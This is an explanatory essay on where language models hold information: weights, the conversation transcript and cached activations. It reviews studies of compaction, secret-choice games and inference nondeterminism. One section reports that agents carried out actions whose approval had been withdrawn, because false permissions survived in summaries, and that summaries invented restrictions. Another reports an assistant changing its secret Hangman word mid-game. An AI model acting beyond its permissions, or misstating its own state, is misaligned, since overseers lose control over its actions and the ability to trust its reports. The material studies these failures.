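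The Munich and London judgments disagree less about how networks work than it may seem. The Munich court considered particular texts that the model reproduced nearly word for word, while the London court considered an image model that, on the evidence presented, stored no copies of the works in question. The experiments on capacity and duplicates are compatible with both findings, since a model can retain a few much-repeated works while keeping no copy of most of its training data. Measurements can't settle the legal question of whether a retained work is a "copy" if it exists only as numbers that yield it on request.

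### Why a conversation leaves the weights alone

In an ordinary deployment, the server only runs forward passes and doesn't calculate a loss or update the weights. If one user's message did change the shared weights, the change would affect everyone else's replies. When a user corrects a mistake and the assistant accepts the correction, it is stored only in the transcript, so another user who asks the same question a minute later can get the original mistake.

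A provider can still use conversations to train a later version. It collects chats from users whose settings allow this, filters them, turns them into training examples and trains the model further on them, which is called fine-tuning. It then tests the new version and replaces the old one. Until then, the information is only in a stored transcript. A peanut allergy that one user mentioned once would probably have little effect on the weights, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed hundreds of exposures to store facts efficiently. In another of their experiments, mixing seven parts of worthless text with one part of useful text cut the capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times in training.

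Fine-tuning also tends to damage what earlier rounds stored. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, taught models several batches of facts in succession. After five further updates, a model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first batch. When they mixed a sample of the earlier material into each new round, it retained 84.8%.

Liu, Lu and colleagues' method also shows why a model's weights can change while its released file stays the same. Many released models are compressed to 4 bits per weight, so an interval of values rounds to the same stored code. The researchers trained each weight only within its interval and saved the differences in a separate file. The running model had learned 83–99% of the new facts, yet rounding its weights reproduced the released codes exactly, and subtracting the saved differences removed the facts.

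### Distilling a prompt into weights

Fine-tuning can also reproduce the effect of a particular prompt. Researchers at Anthropic described this in 2021 under the name context distillation, and others call it prompt distillation. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a prompt *c* followed by a question *x*. A second copy, the student, receives only the question. Training adjusts the student's weights *θ* to reduce the difference between their predictions, measured by

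*L*(*θ*) = KL( *p*_teacher(· | *c*, *x*) ‖ *p*_θ(· | *x*) )

averaged over many questions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the training succeeds, the student behaves as though it had the prompt, and the prompt no longer takes up room in the window.

For the allergy, the prompt could be a note that the user can't eat peanuts, and the questions could be requests for recipes. The student would then leave peanuts out of its recipes on Friday without Monday's message or any saved note. But it would leave them out for everyone, so the provider would need a separate set of changes for each user. A common way to do this is with a low-rank adapter, a small file of numbers that the server adds to the shared weights. The provider could then remove the information by deleting the adapter.

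### Layers that learn while they read

Some newer designs do change weights during use. A network of this kind has ordinary weights, which stay fixed, and a smaller set of "fast weights" that it updates as it reads. In the simplest version, the layer computes a key **k**ₜ and a value **v**ₜ from each token, tries to predict the value from the key, and takes one training step on the error:

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ + *η* (**v**ₜ − *W*ₜ₋₁**k**ₜ) **k**ₜᵀ

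This is the same step that training uses, applied to the loss ½‖*W***k**ₜ − **v**ₜ‖². It also has much the same form as a ROME edit, with an error multiplied by a key. When a later token produces a query similar to **k**ₜ, the updated matrix maps it to something close to **v**ₜ. Updating weights in this way is called test-time training.

Zhoubian and colleagues list several such systems and warn that their weights can drift, become unstable or change in ways that do not help with the task. Titans, described by Google researchers in early 2025, changes its weights more when the input is surprising and lets old content decay. TTT-E2E, from December 2025, uses the ordinary loss for predicting the next token instead of a separate target. A version with 3 billion parameters improved its predictions with longer inputs about as much as a transformer with full attention did, and ran 2.7 times as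 fast at 128,000 tokens. But it was much worse at finding one exact detail in a long text, because the updates compress what they store. In-Place TTT, from 2026, adds fast weights to existing models by updating the second matrix of their feed-forward layers, the same matrix that ROME edits. Its developers reported that it improved the results of a 4-billion-parameter model on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

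In such a model, the fast weights do change during a conversation. They normally return to their trained starting values when a new text begins, and each conversation has its own set. Unless someone saves them, they last only as long as the text being processed. In that respect they are closer to the recurrent state of other designs than to the weights that store the fact about satay sauce.

### A context written as a change of weights

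Even in an ordinary transformer, it is possible to describe the effect of a message as a change of weights. Dherin and colleagues at Google worked this out in 2025, and the algebra is short. Suppose the feed-forward part of a layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W*. Let **a**₀ be that input for the question alone, and **a**₁ the input when Monday's message comes first, since attention then mixes in information from the message. Define

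Δ*W* = *W*(**a**₁ − **a**₀) **a**₀ᵀ / ‖**a**₀‖²

Then (*W* + Δ*W*)**a**₀ = *W***a**₀ + *W*(**a**₁ − **a**₀) = *W***a**₁. The altered matrix without the message gives the same result as the original matrix with it. A matching adjustment to a constant term corrects for the residual stream, which also differs. Zhang and colleagues mention the related idea that learning from examples in a prompt may amount to approximate training with the weights fixed. The equation is exact, but it doesn't show that Δ*W* resembles what training on the message would produce.

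It also doesn't mean that the allergy moved into the weights. Δ*W* depends on **a**₀, so it differs for every question and token position. Calculating it also requires **a**₁, which the network can get only by processing the message. The computer never stores *W* + Δ*W*. If the harness deletes the message, the change is absent from the next forward pass.

A similar formula works in the opposite direction. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) expresses a linear layer trained by gradient descent as a function of its training examples. If the layer started as *W*₀ and each example **x**ₜ changed it by **e**ₜ**x**ₜᵀ, where **e**ₜ is the error scaled by the learning rate, then for a new input **q**

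*W***q** = *W*₀**q** + Σₜ **e**ₜ(**x**ₜ · **q**)

The layer responds as if it were comparing **q** with every training example and adding up the results, much as attention does with earlier tokens. But the matrix stores only the sum of those examples, so deleting the training set would not change the layer's output.

So the same behaviour can be described correctly in terms of either stored text or changed weights, even though the machine stores the information in only one of these forms. It stores the information about satay sauce as weights and, in an ordinary chat, Monday's allergy as text.

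## The transcript: what a conversation records and what it leaves unrecorded

The text that records the allergy mentioned on Monday also contains everything else that an ordinary chat carries from one turn to the next. *Slipstream* (2026) describes an agent's context as its working state because it contains the observations, constraints, partial progress and unfinished goals that the next step depends on.

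If this account is right, the model should follow the text even where a summary has changed it, and anything that never entered the text should have no effect, including a number the model claims to have picked silently.

### What survives a cut or a summary

If the harness drops the oldest messages and Monday's remark about peanuts is among them, the model replies on Friday as it would to someone who never made the remark. Masking removes text by a fixed rule, for example by replacing old tool results with a short placeholder. For compaction, the harness usually has a model write a summary. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) names this as the default in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, although clearing old tool results can work about as well. Some recent methods compress the key-value cache instead of the text.

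The harness in *RECAP* (2026) prompts the model to pause the task and write a handoff summary for another agent, covering progress, key decisions, constraints and next steps. The new context then contains the original task, this instruction, the summary, and the most recent action and its result. The harness discards everything else, including any previous summary.

Under Kalman's definition, a summary merges states. Suppose two users plan a dinner with the assistant, and only one mentions a peanut allergy. If both conversations produce the summary "dinner for six on Friday, noodles preferred", and the harness keeps nothing else, the model will then be equally likely to suggest any given recipe to either user. *KVMem* (2026) makes this argument for any two histories with the same summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the summary is complete before the next question arrives,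 so the summariser cannot select the facts needed to answer it. Later summaries start from earlier ones, so they can lose more facts but cannot recover those already lost.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses in long programming tasks. In one benchmark, an agent had to recreate a command-line program from a copy that it could run but not read. The first message set three rules, which were not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write its own implementation. Compaction replaced that message with a summary, so a rule survived only if the summary restated it. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

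Task scores fell much less. Two models with million-token windows did about equally well whether the harness compacted their context at 160,000 tokens or waited until 380,000. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the agent's ability to reread its code on disk, whereas the rules existed only in the conversation. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which users' constraints survived compaction only about 17% of the time. A remark about an allergy resembles these constraints, since no file contains it unless someone saves it.

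Summaries can also introduce things that never happened. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave small models office and programming tasks and kept a separate ledger of what they had permission to do. Partway through each task, the model wrote a summary, and a fresh copy of the model continued with only that summary and the system prompt. In one set of tasks, at least 1.2% of the summaries from Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those from gpt-oss-20b stated a restriction that the ledger did not support. False permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%.

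To test whether such sentences mattered, Chu restored each task to the moment of the summary and reran the successor with neutral filler in place of the false sentence. In one task, a colleague had approved a renaming and later withdrawn the approval. The approval was still in the summary, and the successor carried out the renaming in two of four runs. It did so in none of the runs when filler replaced that sentence, and in all four when filler replaced a different one. Four runs are too few to prove much, but over two follow-up replays, removing false permissions cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and in a later set from 17 to 11 in 48. The successor often acted on the summary when it differed from what had happened.

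Removing invented restrictions had less effect. In Chu's preplanned test, successors asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 with the filler, a difference that chance could easily explain. In one case, the successor still asked when Chu replaced the restriction with filler, but not when Chu replaced it with the true permission. The rest of a summary may imply a restriction even without the sentence that states it.

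### Twenty questions without an object

Suppose a user asks an assistant to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that the assistant does not pick an object at the start. It produces each answer to fit the earlier ones, and picks an object only when the user gives up and asks for it. To check this, they proposed having the program generate its last reply again, which many chat programs allow. The assistant will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers, whereas a person who had an object in mind from the beginning would name the same one both times.

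That person might pick a violin in the next game, but in each game they choose before anyone asks about it. The equivalent in a language model would be a run-specific choice, one that differs between runs of the same conversation and is already settled when the model reports it. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that a standard model cannot make such a choice silently. Suppose a user asks the model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10, and it replies "DONE". Every run that reaches this point contains the same tokens. With fixed weights, the same tokens produce the same activations, apart from rounding, so one run cannot contain a 7 where another contains a 3. If the model later answers "7" in one run and "3" in another, the runs diverged when the sampling program drew the answer. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating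 the later answer as proof of an earlier choice.

The argument is compatible with preferences that all runs share. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) studies when a model's preference among a fixed set of answers becomes stable, which can happen before the model has written any of them. A model might likewise strongly prefer 7 as soon as it reads the request. But it would then prefer 7 in every run, so the preference would not be a choice made for one particular game.

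Runs can also diverge through the wording of the reply. A Hangman host that prints six blanks in one run and seven in another has chosen a different word length in each run, and the blanks record that choice. Shanahan and colleagues mention that a model could write down the whole object, either in a hidden monologue or in coded form within the visible dialogue. In all these cases, the text that the network reads contains the choice.

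### The number game

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, looked for statistical evidence of silent choices. Each trial began with a request that the model think of a whole number from 1 to *n* without saying it, followed by an acknowledgement that it had done so. They then asked whether the number was one particular value, *i*, and told the model to answer yes or no. They ran 200 separate trials for each value of *i*.

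If a player holds a number *x* from before the question and answers honestly, it says yes only when *x* = *i*. The probability of a yes is then the probability that *x* equals *i*, and

Σᵢ P(yes | "Is it *i*?") = Σᵢ P(*x* = *i*) = 1

because *x* must be one of the *n* numbers.

With ten numbers, the sum was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, which answered "no" almost every time, whatever the number. The other six ranged from 0.205 for o3-mini to 1.195 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were in effect estimating whether a guess was likely to be right. A single guess out of ten is probably wrong, so "no" is the likelier reply. This explanation fits the results only roughly. For one version of GPT-4o, the sum fell as expected from 2.18 with three numbers to 0.08 with twenty, but it was 0 with only two.

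A sum far from 1 is good evidence against an honest player with a number in mind, but a sum near 1 shows very little. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, of which the number 7 contributed 0.605. At a temperature of 0.1, which makes sampling favour the most probable tokens more, the sum was 0.985 and 7 contributed 0.895. A program that keeps no record of any game would score exactly 1 if it always answered yes to 7 and no to everything else, or if it answered yes at random one time in ten.

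### The Yes-No game

Huang and colleagues also asked two models to keep an object in mind, then asked them up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A program tracked which of 60 possible objects still fitted all the answers, and the model failed as soon as none did. GPT-4o passed 13.5% of 200 trials, and GPT-4o mini passed none. A model with no object in mind can still pass by making each new answer fit the earlier ones in the transcript. But it has more answers to take into account with every question, while a player who has an object in mind only needs to check each question against that object.

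Huang and colleagues blame the contradictions mainly on the missing object, but their control conditions give this explanation limited support. When they told GPT-4o the object at every step, it passed 21.0% of trials. When they also supplied the correct rankings of objects by size, weight and so on, it passed 27.5%. The rankings alone lowered the rate to 3.0%. GPT-4o still failed nearly three-quarters of the trials when given both the object and the rankings. Many of these failures must therefore have another cause, such as mistaken comparisons.

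The test is also strict. A player with an independent 1-in-200 chance of contradicting itself on each question would answer all 250 without a contradiction only about 29% of the time. A newer model would probably pass more often because it made fewer mistakes, whether or not it had an object, so the pass rate is a poor measure of memory.

A third experiment, based on a mind-reading trick, has a similar weakness. The model is asked to think of four numbers, repeat the list, and then move and remove items as instructed. It then reports the last number left and a number it set aside earlier, which always match if the routine is followed correctly. Models that answered directly gave matching numbers in at most 26% of trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, did so in all 150. But R1 could have invented four numbers after the last instruction and worked through the whole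 routine then. A model could also pass by giving the same number twice.

### What the Hangman theorem excludes

In Hangman, the host chooses a word, prints a blank for each letter, and fills in the blanks as the player guesses letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, offer a proof that a model restricted to the visible conversation cannot do this properly. Let *H* be the conversation so far, *x* the player's next guess, and *R*(*s*, *H*, *x*) the reply that the rules require if the secret word is *s*. A public-only agent draws its reply *y* from probabilities that depend only on what both sides can see:

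*y* ~ π(· | *H*, *x*)

Baldelli and colleagues' theorem is that no public-only agent can guarantee both hidden-state consistency and public underdetermination. Hidden-state consistency means that, for some fixed word *s*, every reply is the one the rules require. Public underdetermination means that the conversation stays compatible with at least one other word until the rules leave only one possibility.

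The proof uses a point in the game where two words still fit. Suppose the board shows a P followed by five blanks, so the word could be "planet" or "puzzle", and the player guesses N. The host must fill in the fourth letter if the secret is "planet", and say that there is no N if it is "puzzle". But *H* and *x* are the same in both cases, so the agent's probabilities are also the same, and the two replies cannot both be certain.

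This proof assumes that either word could be the secret behind the same conversation. That assumption fails for a model that always plays "planet", because its secret is never "puzzle". The model's replies follow the rules for "planet" throughout, and the board stays compatible with other words until the player's guesses exclude them. The model therefore meets both requirements as Baldelli and colleagues define them, using only its weights and the public conversation.

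A public-only agent can even play a different word from one game to the next. Let *C*ₜ be the set of dictionary words that fit the conversation after *t* guesses, with |*C*ₜ| the number of words in it. Suppose the agent gives each possible reply with a probability equal to the share of the remaining words that would require it. The probability of a whole series of *T* replies is then

(|*C*₁| / |*C*₀|) × (|*C*₂| / |*C*₁|) × … × (|*C*_T| / |*C*_{T−1}|) = |*C*_T| / |*C*₀|

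This is the share of words in the dictionary that would have led to exactly those replies. A host who drew a word at random before the first guess would give those replies with the same probability. Someone who sees only complete games therefore can't tell the two hosts apart, and every game fits at least one word from beginning to end.

The argument does rule out a secret that controls the replies but can differ while the public text stays the same. A reply that depended on such a secret would depend on something besides *H* and *x*, which are all a public-only agent has. Shkolnikov's point about identical transcripts is essentially the same. An experimenter has to return to one point in a game and continue from it more than once to tell a word chosen in advance from one that emerges reply by reply.

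### Continuing one game several times

Baldelli and colleagues did this with Hangman and with a medical exercise in which the model keeps an illness secret and answers questions about symptoms. They stopped each game after four turns and copied the conversation. In one copy, they asked the agent to reveal its secret. In each of five others, they named a candidate and asked whether it was the secret. All five candidates were meant to fit the conversation, and one was the answer from the first copy. The agent passed if it confirmed that answer, rejected the other four, and had not given the secret away earlier. The researchers ran 50 games for each combination of agent, task and model, using two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss and two of Qwen3.

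| Agent | What it reads besides the public conversation | Passed, Hangman | Passed, medical exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Four retrieval systems | Notes drawn from the public conversation | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| Retained reasoning | All of its own earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes, updated when the model decides | Its latest note | 12–78% | 14–50% |
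| Private notes, updated every turn | Its latest note | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The ranges cover the four models, and the last two rows are for agents that rewrite the whole note at each update. Stopping the game at a different turn made little difference. With gpt-oss-120b in Hangman, the plain model passed 8–18% of games when stopped at turns 2, 4, 6 and 8, compared with 96–98% for the agent that updated its notes every turn.

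The retrieval systems save facts from a conversation in a database and later copy the relevant ones into the context. In Hangman, they saved the rules and the letters the player had guessed, but they couldn't retrieve the secret word because it had never appeared in the public conversation. When agents had private notes, the model wrote the word down and the harness put the note back into the context on every turn. The note usually took fewer than 100 tokens, roughly a tenth of what the retained reasoning needed.

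Agents with private notes could still fail. No agent using Qwen3-32B scored above 20% on the medical exercise, and this model tended to name the illness openly. In Hangman, the plain gpt-oss-120b often confirmed several words at once, while the plain gpt-oss-20b usually rejected every candidate, including the one it had revealed. Baldelli and colleagues warn that a medical student who practised with such a model might not notice that its answers were not based on a single illness.

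Some agents without private notes may pass because they favour certain answers. When asked to reveal its secret, gpt-oss-120b named "planet" most often, and in the medical exercise it strongly preferred sarcoidosis. An agent that gives the same favourite answer in every copy of the conversation passes without any record, just as a model that always plays "planet" meets the requirements of the theorem. This might explain how one retrieval system, Mem0, reached 50% on the medical exercise with gpt-oss-120b, close to the 54% for retained reasoning. An experimenter could distinguish a stored word from a favourite by changing the word in the note and checking whether the replies change too.

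In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues also asked three commercial assistants to host Hangman. Google's Gemini 3 settled on "GALAXY" in its displayed reasoning summary, then printed six blanks. When the player asked for an A, the secret word in its new reasoning was "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A. Both words have six letters, and the blanks were the only record of the original choice in the visible conversation.

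When the researchers asked whether the word was written down anywhere, Gemini answered that it was not and offered to restart with a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the word. The player could use the code to check at the end whether the word had been changed. But the hash would not solve the memory problem, because a model cannot directly recover a word from its hash.

### When the choice is in the context

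Shkolnikov compared an unrecorded choice with a recorded one in two recent open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov gave each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The test harness supplied this reply and the answers to any later yes-or-no questions, so every run of a given game had the same transcript. Shkolnikov then asked which option the model had chosen, and calculated the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling one. The probability was spread across the ten options.

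In a second version, the system prompt stated that the secret choice for this game was option 8. The models put about 99.9% of the probability on option 8, and when asked for the number listed under that option, they answered correctly in all 160 cases. In a third version, Shkolnikov let sampling select an option and added the result to the history. Later answers matched it in about 99% of cases. This choice came from the model's own probabilities and could differ between runs, so it was fully run-specific, but only once it was written as text.

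When asked why they had picked an option, the models also gave reasons for whichever one was in the history, even if sampling had selected it a moment before. If the system prompt had supplied a reason along with the choice, they repeated that reason. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model had that reason when the choice was made.

The harness gave every run the same text, so no run held a choice of its own before the question. The experiment shows how reliably these models keep a choice once it is in the context. The plain agents in Hangman may have been just as capable of keeping to a word, but their context didn't contain one.

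### Drifting answers

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, interpret similar behaviour differently. They too had models secretly select one of ten numbers, or one of ten things, and answer questions about it. After each answer, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which option the model had selected, so that the extra question would not affect the game. They treat the probabilities of the ten options at that point as the model's internal belief. The favoured option changed on 43% of turns for GPT-4o and 17% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6 in the number version, and on 23% and 11% in the version with things. Nearly every game had at least one change. They conclude that the models could not hold on to an unstated goal.

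Their interpretation has some support. For most models they set the temperature to 0, which makes the program always take the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the changes. Each further question and answer changed which option the model favoured, and it is reasonable to call that option a belief about the target. But a belief in this sense depends only on the text so far, including the question that asks for it. The first answer doesn't show that the model had already selected a target, so a different answer later need not mean that it lost one.

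Shkolnikov repeated the procedure with and without a recorded choice. The answers drifted much as Luo and colleagues had found when no choice was recorded, but the drift fell to almost zero when one was. Luo and colleagues also report that the goal shifts unless the context contains the target, so they and Shkolnikov agree on the behaviour. They disagree about whether the drifting answers ever reported a choice. Shkolnikov's interpretation that they did not is better supported, because runs with identical transcripts have nowhere to store different choices.

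Luo and colleagues also tried to reduce the drift by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its probabilities on each turn close to those it had given at the first check. Drift fell from 37% of turns to 14%. Such training can make a model favour the same option more consistently when it is given the same list. But an AI judge found contradictory yes-or-no answers in every game, before and after training. The model named the same target more consistently when asked, but its answers to the player still did not follow from any one target.

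## Cached activations: when the key-value cache repeats the text and when it holds more

The claim that runs with identical transcripts cannot store different choices assumes that a transcript determines everything the server computes from it. This provably holds for the key-value cache in an ordinary chat. But if software deletes part of a conversation and keeps activations that the network computed while that part was still in its context, the remaining text no longer determines the cache.

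### What attention stores and reads

Let **h**ⱼ be the residual-stream vector at position *j* as it enters a layer, rescaled to a standard size. The layer multiplies it by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

**q**ⱼ = *R*ⱼ*W*_q **h**ⱼ, **k**ⱼ = *R*ⱼ*W*_k **h**ⱼ, **v**ⱼ = *W*_v **h**ⱼ

Here *R*ⱼ is a rotation that depends only on the position number, and it lets the network take word order into account. For the newest position, *t*, the layer compares the query with every key so far and turns the results into proportions that add up to 1:

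*a*ⱼ = exp(**q**ₜ · **k**ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(**q**ₜ · **k**ᵢ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of a key. It mixes the values in those proportions, **o**ₜ = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ**v**ⱼ, and adds the result to the residual stream after multiplying it by one more matrix. A layer does this in several heads at once, each with its own matrices. The feed-forward part then makes its contribution, and the sum enters the next layer.

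Only position *t* uses the query **q**ₜ, so the server can discard it after one step. Every later position needs the key **k**ₜ and the value **v**ₜ. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich et al., 2025) divides inference into two phases. During prefill, the server runs the whole prompt through the network and fills the cache. During decoding, it handles one new token at a time, reads all the stored keys and values, and appends one new key-value pair per head in every layer.

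Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, calculate the size of the cache for Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model. It has 34 layers with four key-value heads each, and every key or value consists of 256 numbers of two bytes:

2 × 34 × 4 × 256 × 2 bytes = 139,264 bytes, or 136 KB per token

The first 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. The token is an integer that fits in four bytes, so the cache is about 35,000 times as large as the token list it comes from. In 29 of Gemma's layers, attention covers only a window of recent tokens. Once a text is longer than that window, the server can discard old entries in those layers, so each further token adds only about 20 KB of lasting entries, all in the other five layers. Large caches also slow a server down. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that one processor running an 8-billion-parameter Llama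 model produced 77 times as many tokens per second with contexts of 1,000 tokens as with contexts of 120,000.

### Why the text determines the cache

The keys and values cached at position *j* depend only on tokens 1 to *j* and the weights. The vector that enters the first layer at each position comes from a table with one row per token in the vocabulary, so it depends only on the token at that position and the weights. Each layer computes its queries, keys and values from the vectors that enter it. Attention at position *j* mixes values only from positions 1 to *j*, and the feed-forward part treats each position separately, so the vector that leaves the layer at position *j* still depends only on tokens 1 to *j* and the weights. That vector enters the next layer, where the same reasoning applies, and so on through the network.

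A server that loses an ordinary cache can therefore rebuild it from the transcript, and a model that has replied "DONE" cannot have stored a secret number in the cache.

Qasim and colleagues checked this on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens with its cache and 30 without it, always choosing the most probable token. Without the cache, the model reprocessed the full text at every step. The two outputs were identical for all six models. Generation took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache, and the gap would grow with longer texts.

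In another test they replaced the residual-stream vectors for "What language is spoken in France?" with those for "What is the capital of Australia?" at a single layer. Whichever layer they chose, the model answered "Canberra", with exactly the probabilities it gave when asked about Australia. This had to happen, because the layers above the replacement depend only on the new vectors. But the result covers only the next token. To process the token after that, the layers below the replacement need their own keys and values for the earlier positions, which the new vectors don't supply.

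Qasim and colleagues' proposal for saving memory has the same difficulty. They would store one residual-stream vector per token and recompute keys and values from it when needed. For Gemma this vector takes 5,120 bytes, 27 times less than the cache. But each layer computes its keys from the vector that enters that layer, and storing one vector for each of the 34 layers would take 174,080 bytes per token, a quarter more than the cache. A single vector suffices only if it is the one that enters the first layer. That vector contains only the token's identity, so the server would have to run the whole network again to get the rest.

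Their reconstruction method also failed one test on Gemma. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday plausibility, fell from 49.2% with the cache to 25.0% without it, about what guessing would achieve. The method did not reproduce the rules that Gemma's windowed layers use. Rerunning the ordinary model on the full text had given the same 30 tokens as using the cache, so the failure is a fault in the reconstruction method and not evidence that the cache holds more than the text.

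### Rounding on real servers

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. The AI company Thinking Machines gives an example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1.

Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects how the processor splits up its sums. The same request can therefore produce slightly different activations at busy and quiet times. Some software also sums cached entries separately from new ones, so reusing a cache changes the order of addition too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names both batching and cache reuse as causes of varying output in SGLang, a widely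 used program for running models.

These differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different replies. The replies were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Qasim and colleagues' runs of 30 tokens on an Apple computer were probably too short to show much of this divergence.

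*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared runs with and without a cache on three small models. In a controlled test with 600 problems per model, the chosen token differed about 1% of the time with 16-bit numbers and never with 32-bit numbers, which fits rounding well. The main result, that the two kinds of run produced different text in all 31,500 pairs, is harder to explain by rounding. In those runs, the average gap between the probabilities was about a hundred times as large as in the controlled test at the same precision, so something else in the set-up may have contributed.

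The type of processor also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% and reply length by up to 9,000 tokens, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of every addition in the network's matrix multiplications and got identical bits from three generations of Nvidia processors.

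Cooper and colleagues also traced some apparent hardware differences to a change in the text. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt, so the text changed when their tests ran past midnight. As many as 37.6% of prompts then gave different results on different processors, but the effect disappeared when they kept the date constant.

A rebuilt cache may differ slightly from the one it replaces because of rounding. These differences come from the load on the server and the type of processor, so they don't give the model a place to store a number it has secretly chosen. Thinking Machines points out that no information passes between users whose requests are processed in the same batch.

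### When the text goes and the activations stay

*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. In the training data, blocks averaged about 1,150 tokens and summaries averaged 194. Once a summary is complete, the software removes the block's keys and values from the cache and keeps the summary's. The model continues from the original problem, the summaries so far and the block it is working on.

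The network computed the keys and values of each summary while the block was still in the context window. By the induction above, they depend on every token the network could attend to at that point, including those the software has since removed. Two different blocks could therefore produce identical summaries but different cached keys and values.

To test whether this affects the answers, Kontonis and colleagues ran one trained model, based on Qwen3-8B, in two modes. The normal mode kept the summaries' original cache entries. The other discarded the cache after each summary and recomputed it from the problem and the summaries alone. In both modes the model wrote each summary with the full block in view, so recomputing the cache changed the stored numbers but not the summary's words. Accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, was 66.1% with the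 original entries and 50.8% with the recomputed ones.

The first figure averages 64 attempts at each problem and the second averages eight. With eight attempts, the sampling error is about three percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 15-point drop. Lost information may not explain all of it, however. In training, the model had only continued from summaries whose entries it had computed while it could attend to the block. The recomputed entries were therefore unfamiliar input, which may have caused some of the errors. Retraining the model with recomputed entries would separate the two explanations.

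In a second experiment, Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of real reasoning texts. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to read the digits from a summary's cached keys and values. The summary text contained no mention of the passcode. No passcode appeared in both the training and test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising codes.

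| Summary whose cache entries the probe reads | Could attend to the passcode? | Digits correct, Qwen3-8B | Digits correct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before the passcode | No | 10% (chance) | 10% (chance) |
| Second, right after the passcode's block | Yes | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third, after the software removed that block | No | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The third summary could have received the digits only through entries computed while the passcode was visible, such as those of the second summary. The digits were almost undetectable in its fourth layer and clearest in its last. This matches the formulas, in which a first-layer entry depends only on its own token and information from other positions arrives as the vectors pass through further layers. In a small four-layer model, the trace weakened with distance but was still detectable seven steps later. It was equally strong at different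 stages of training, which suggests that it comes from the architecture rather than from learning.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. The passcode had no bearing on the mathematics, so this experiment shows only that details of a removed block survive in the cache. The test with recomputed entries shows that the cache affects the answers, but not which details matter. Together, the two results are good evidence that the cache can carry memory that the remaining text does not. Reading the summaries to check what the model had kept would not have revealed the passcode.

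### Whether the model reads what the cache holds

Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, separated what a model writes into its cache from what it later reads there. In one task, the model reads sentences such as "Box F has the needle" and then "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B", and must say what is in Box F. After the model had processed all the text, they blocked attention to the sentences that name the items. This left only the cache entries for the swap sentence, which doesn't mention any item.

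Three ordinary models answered at most 6% of these questions correctly. Wu and Shomali then trained a low-rank adapter that took effect only while the model processed the question and its answer. The unmodified network had written the cache, so the adapter could change only how the model read it. With the adapter, the models got 75–100% right. An adapter trained on the same questions with every sentence visible reached at most 25%. So the cache entries for a sentence that names no items held information about which item was where, but the models could not use it without further training.

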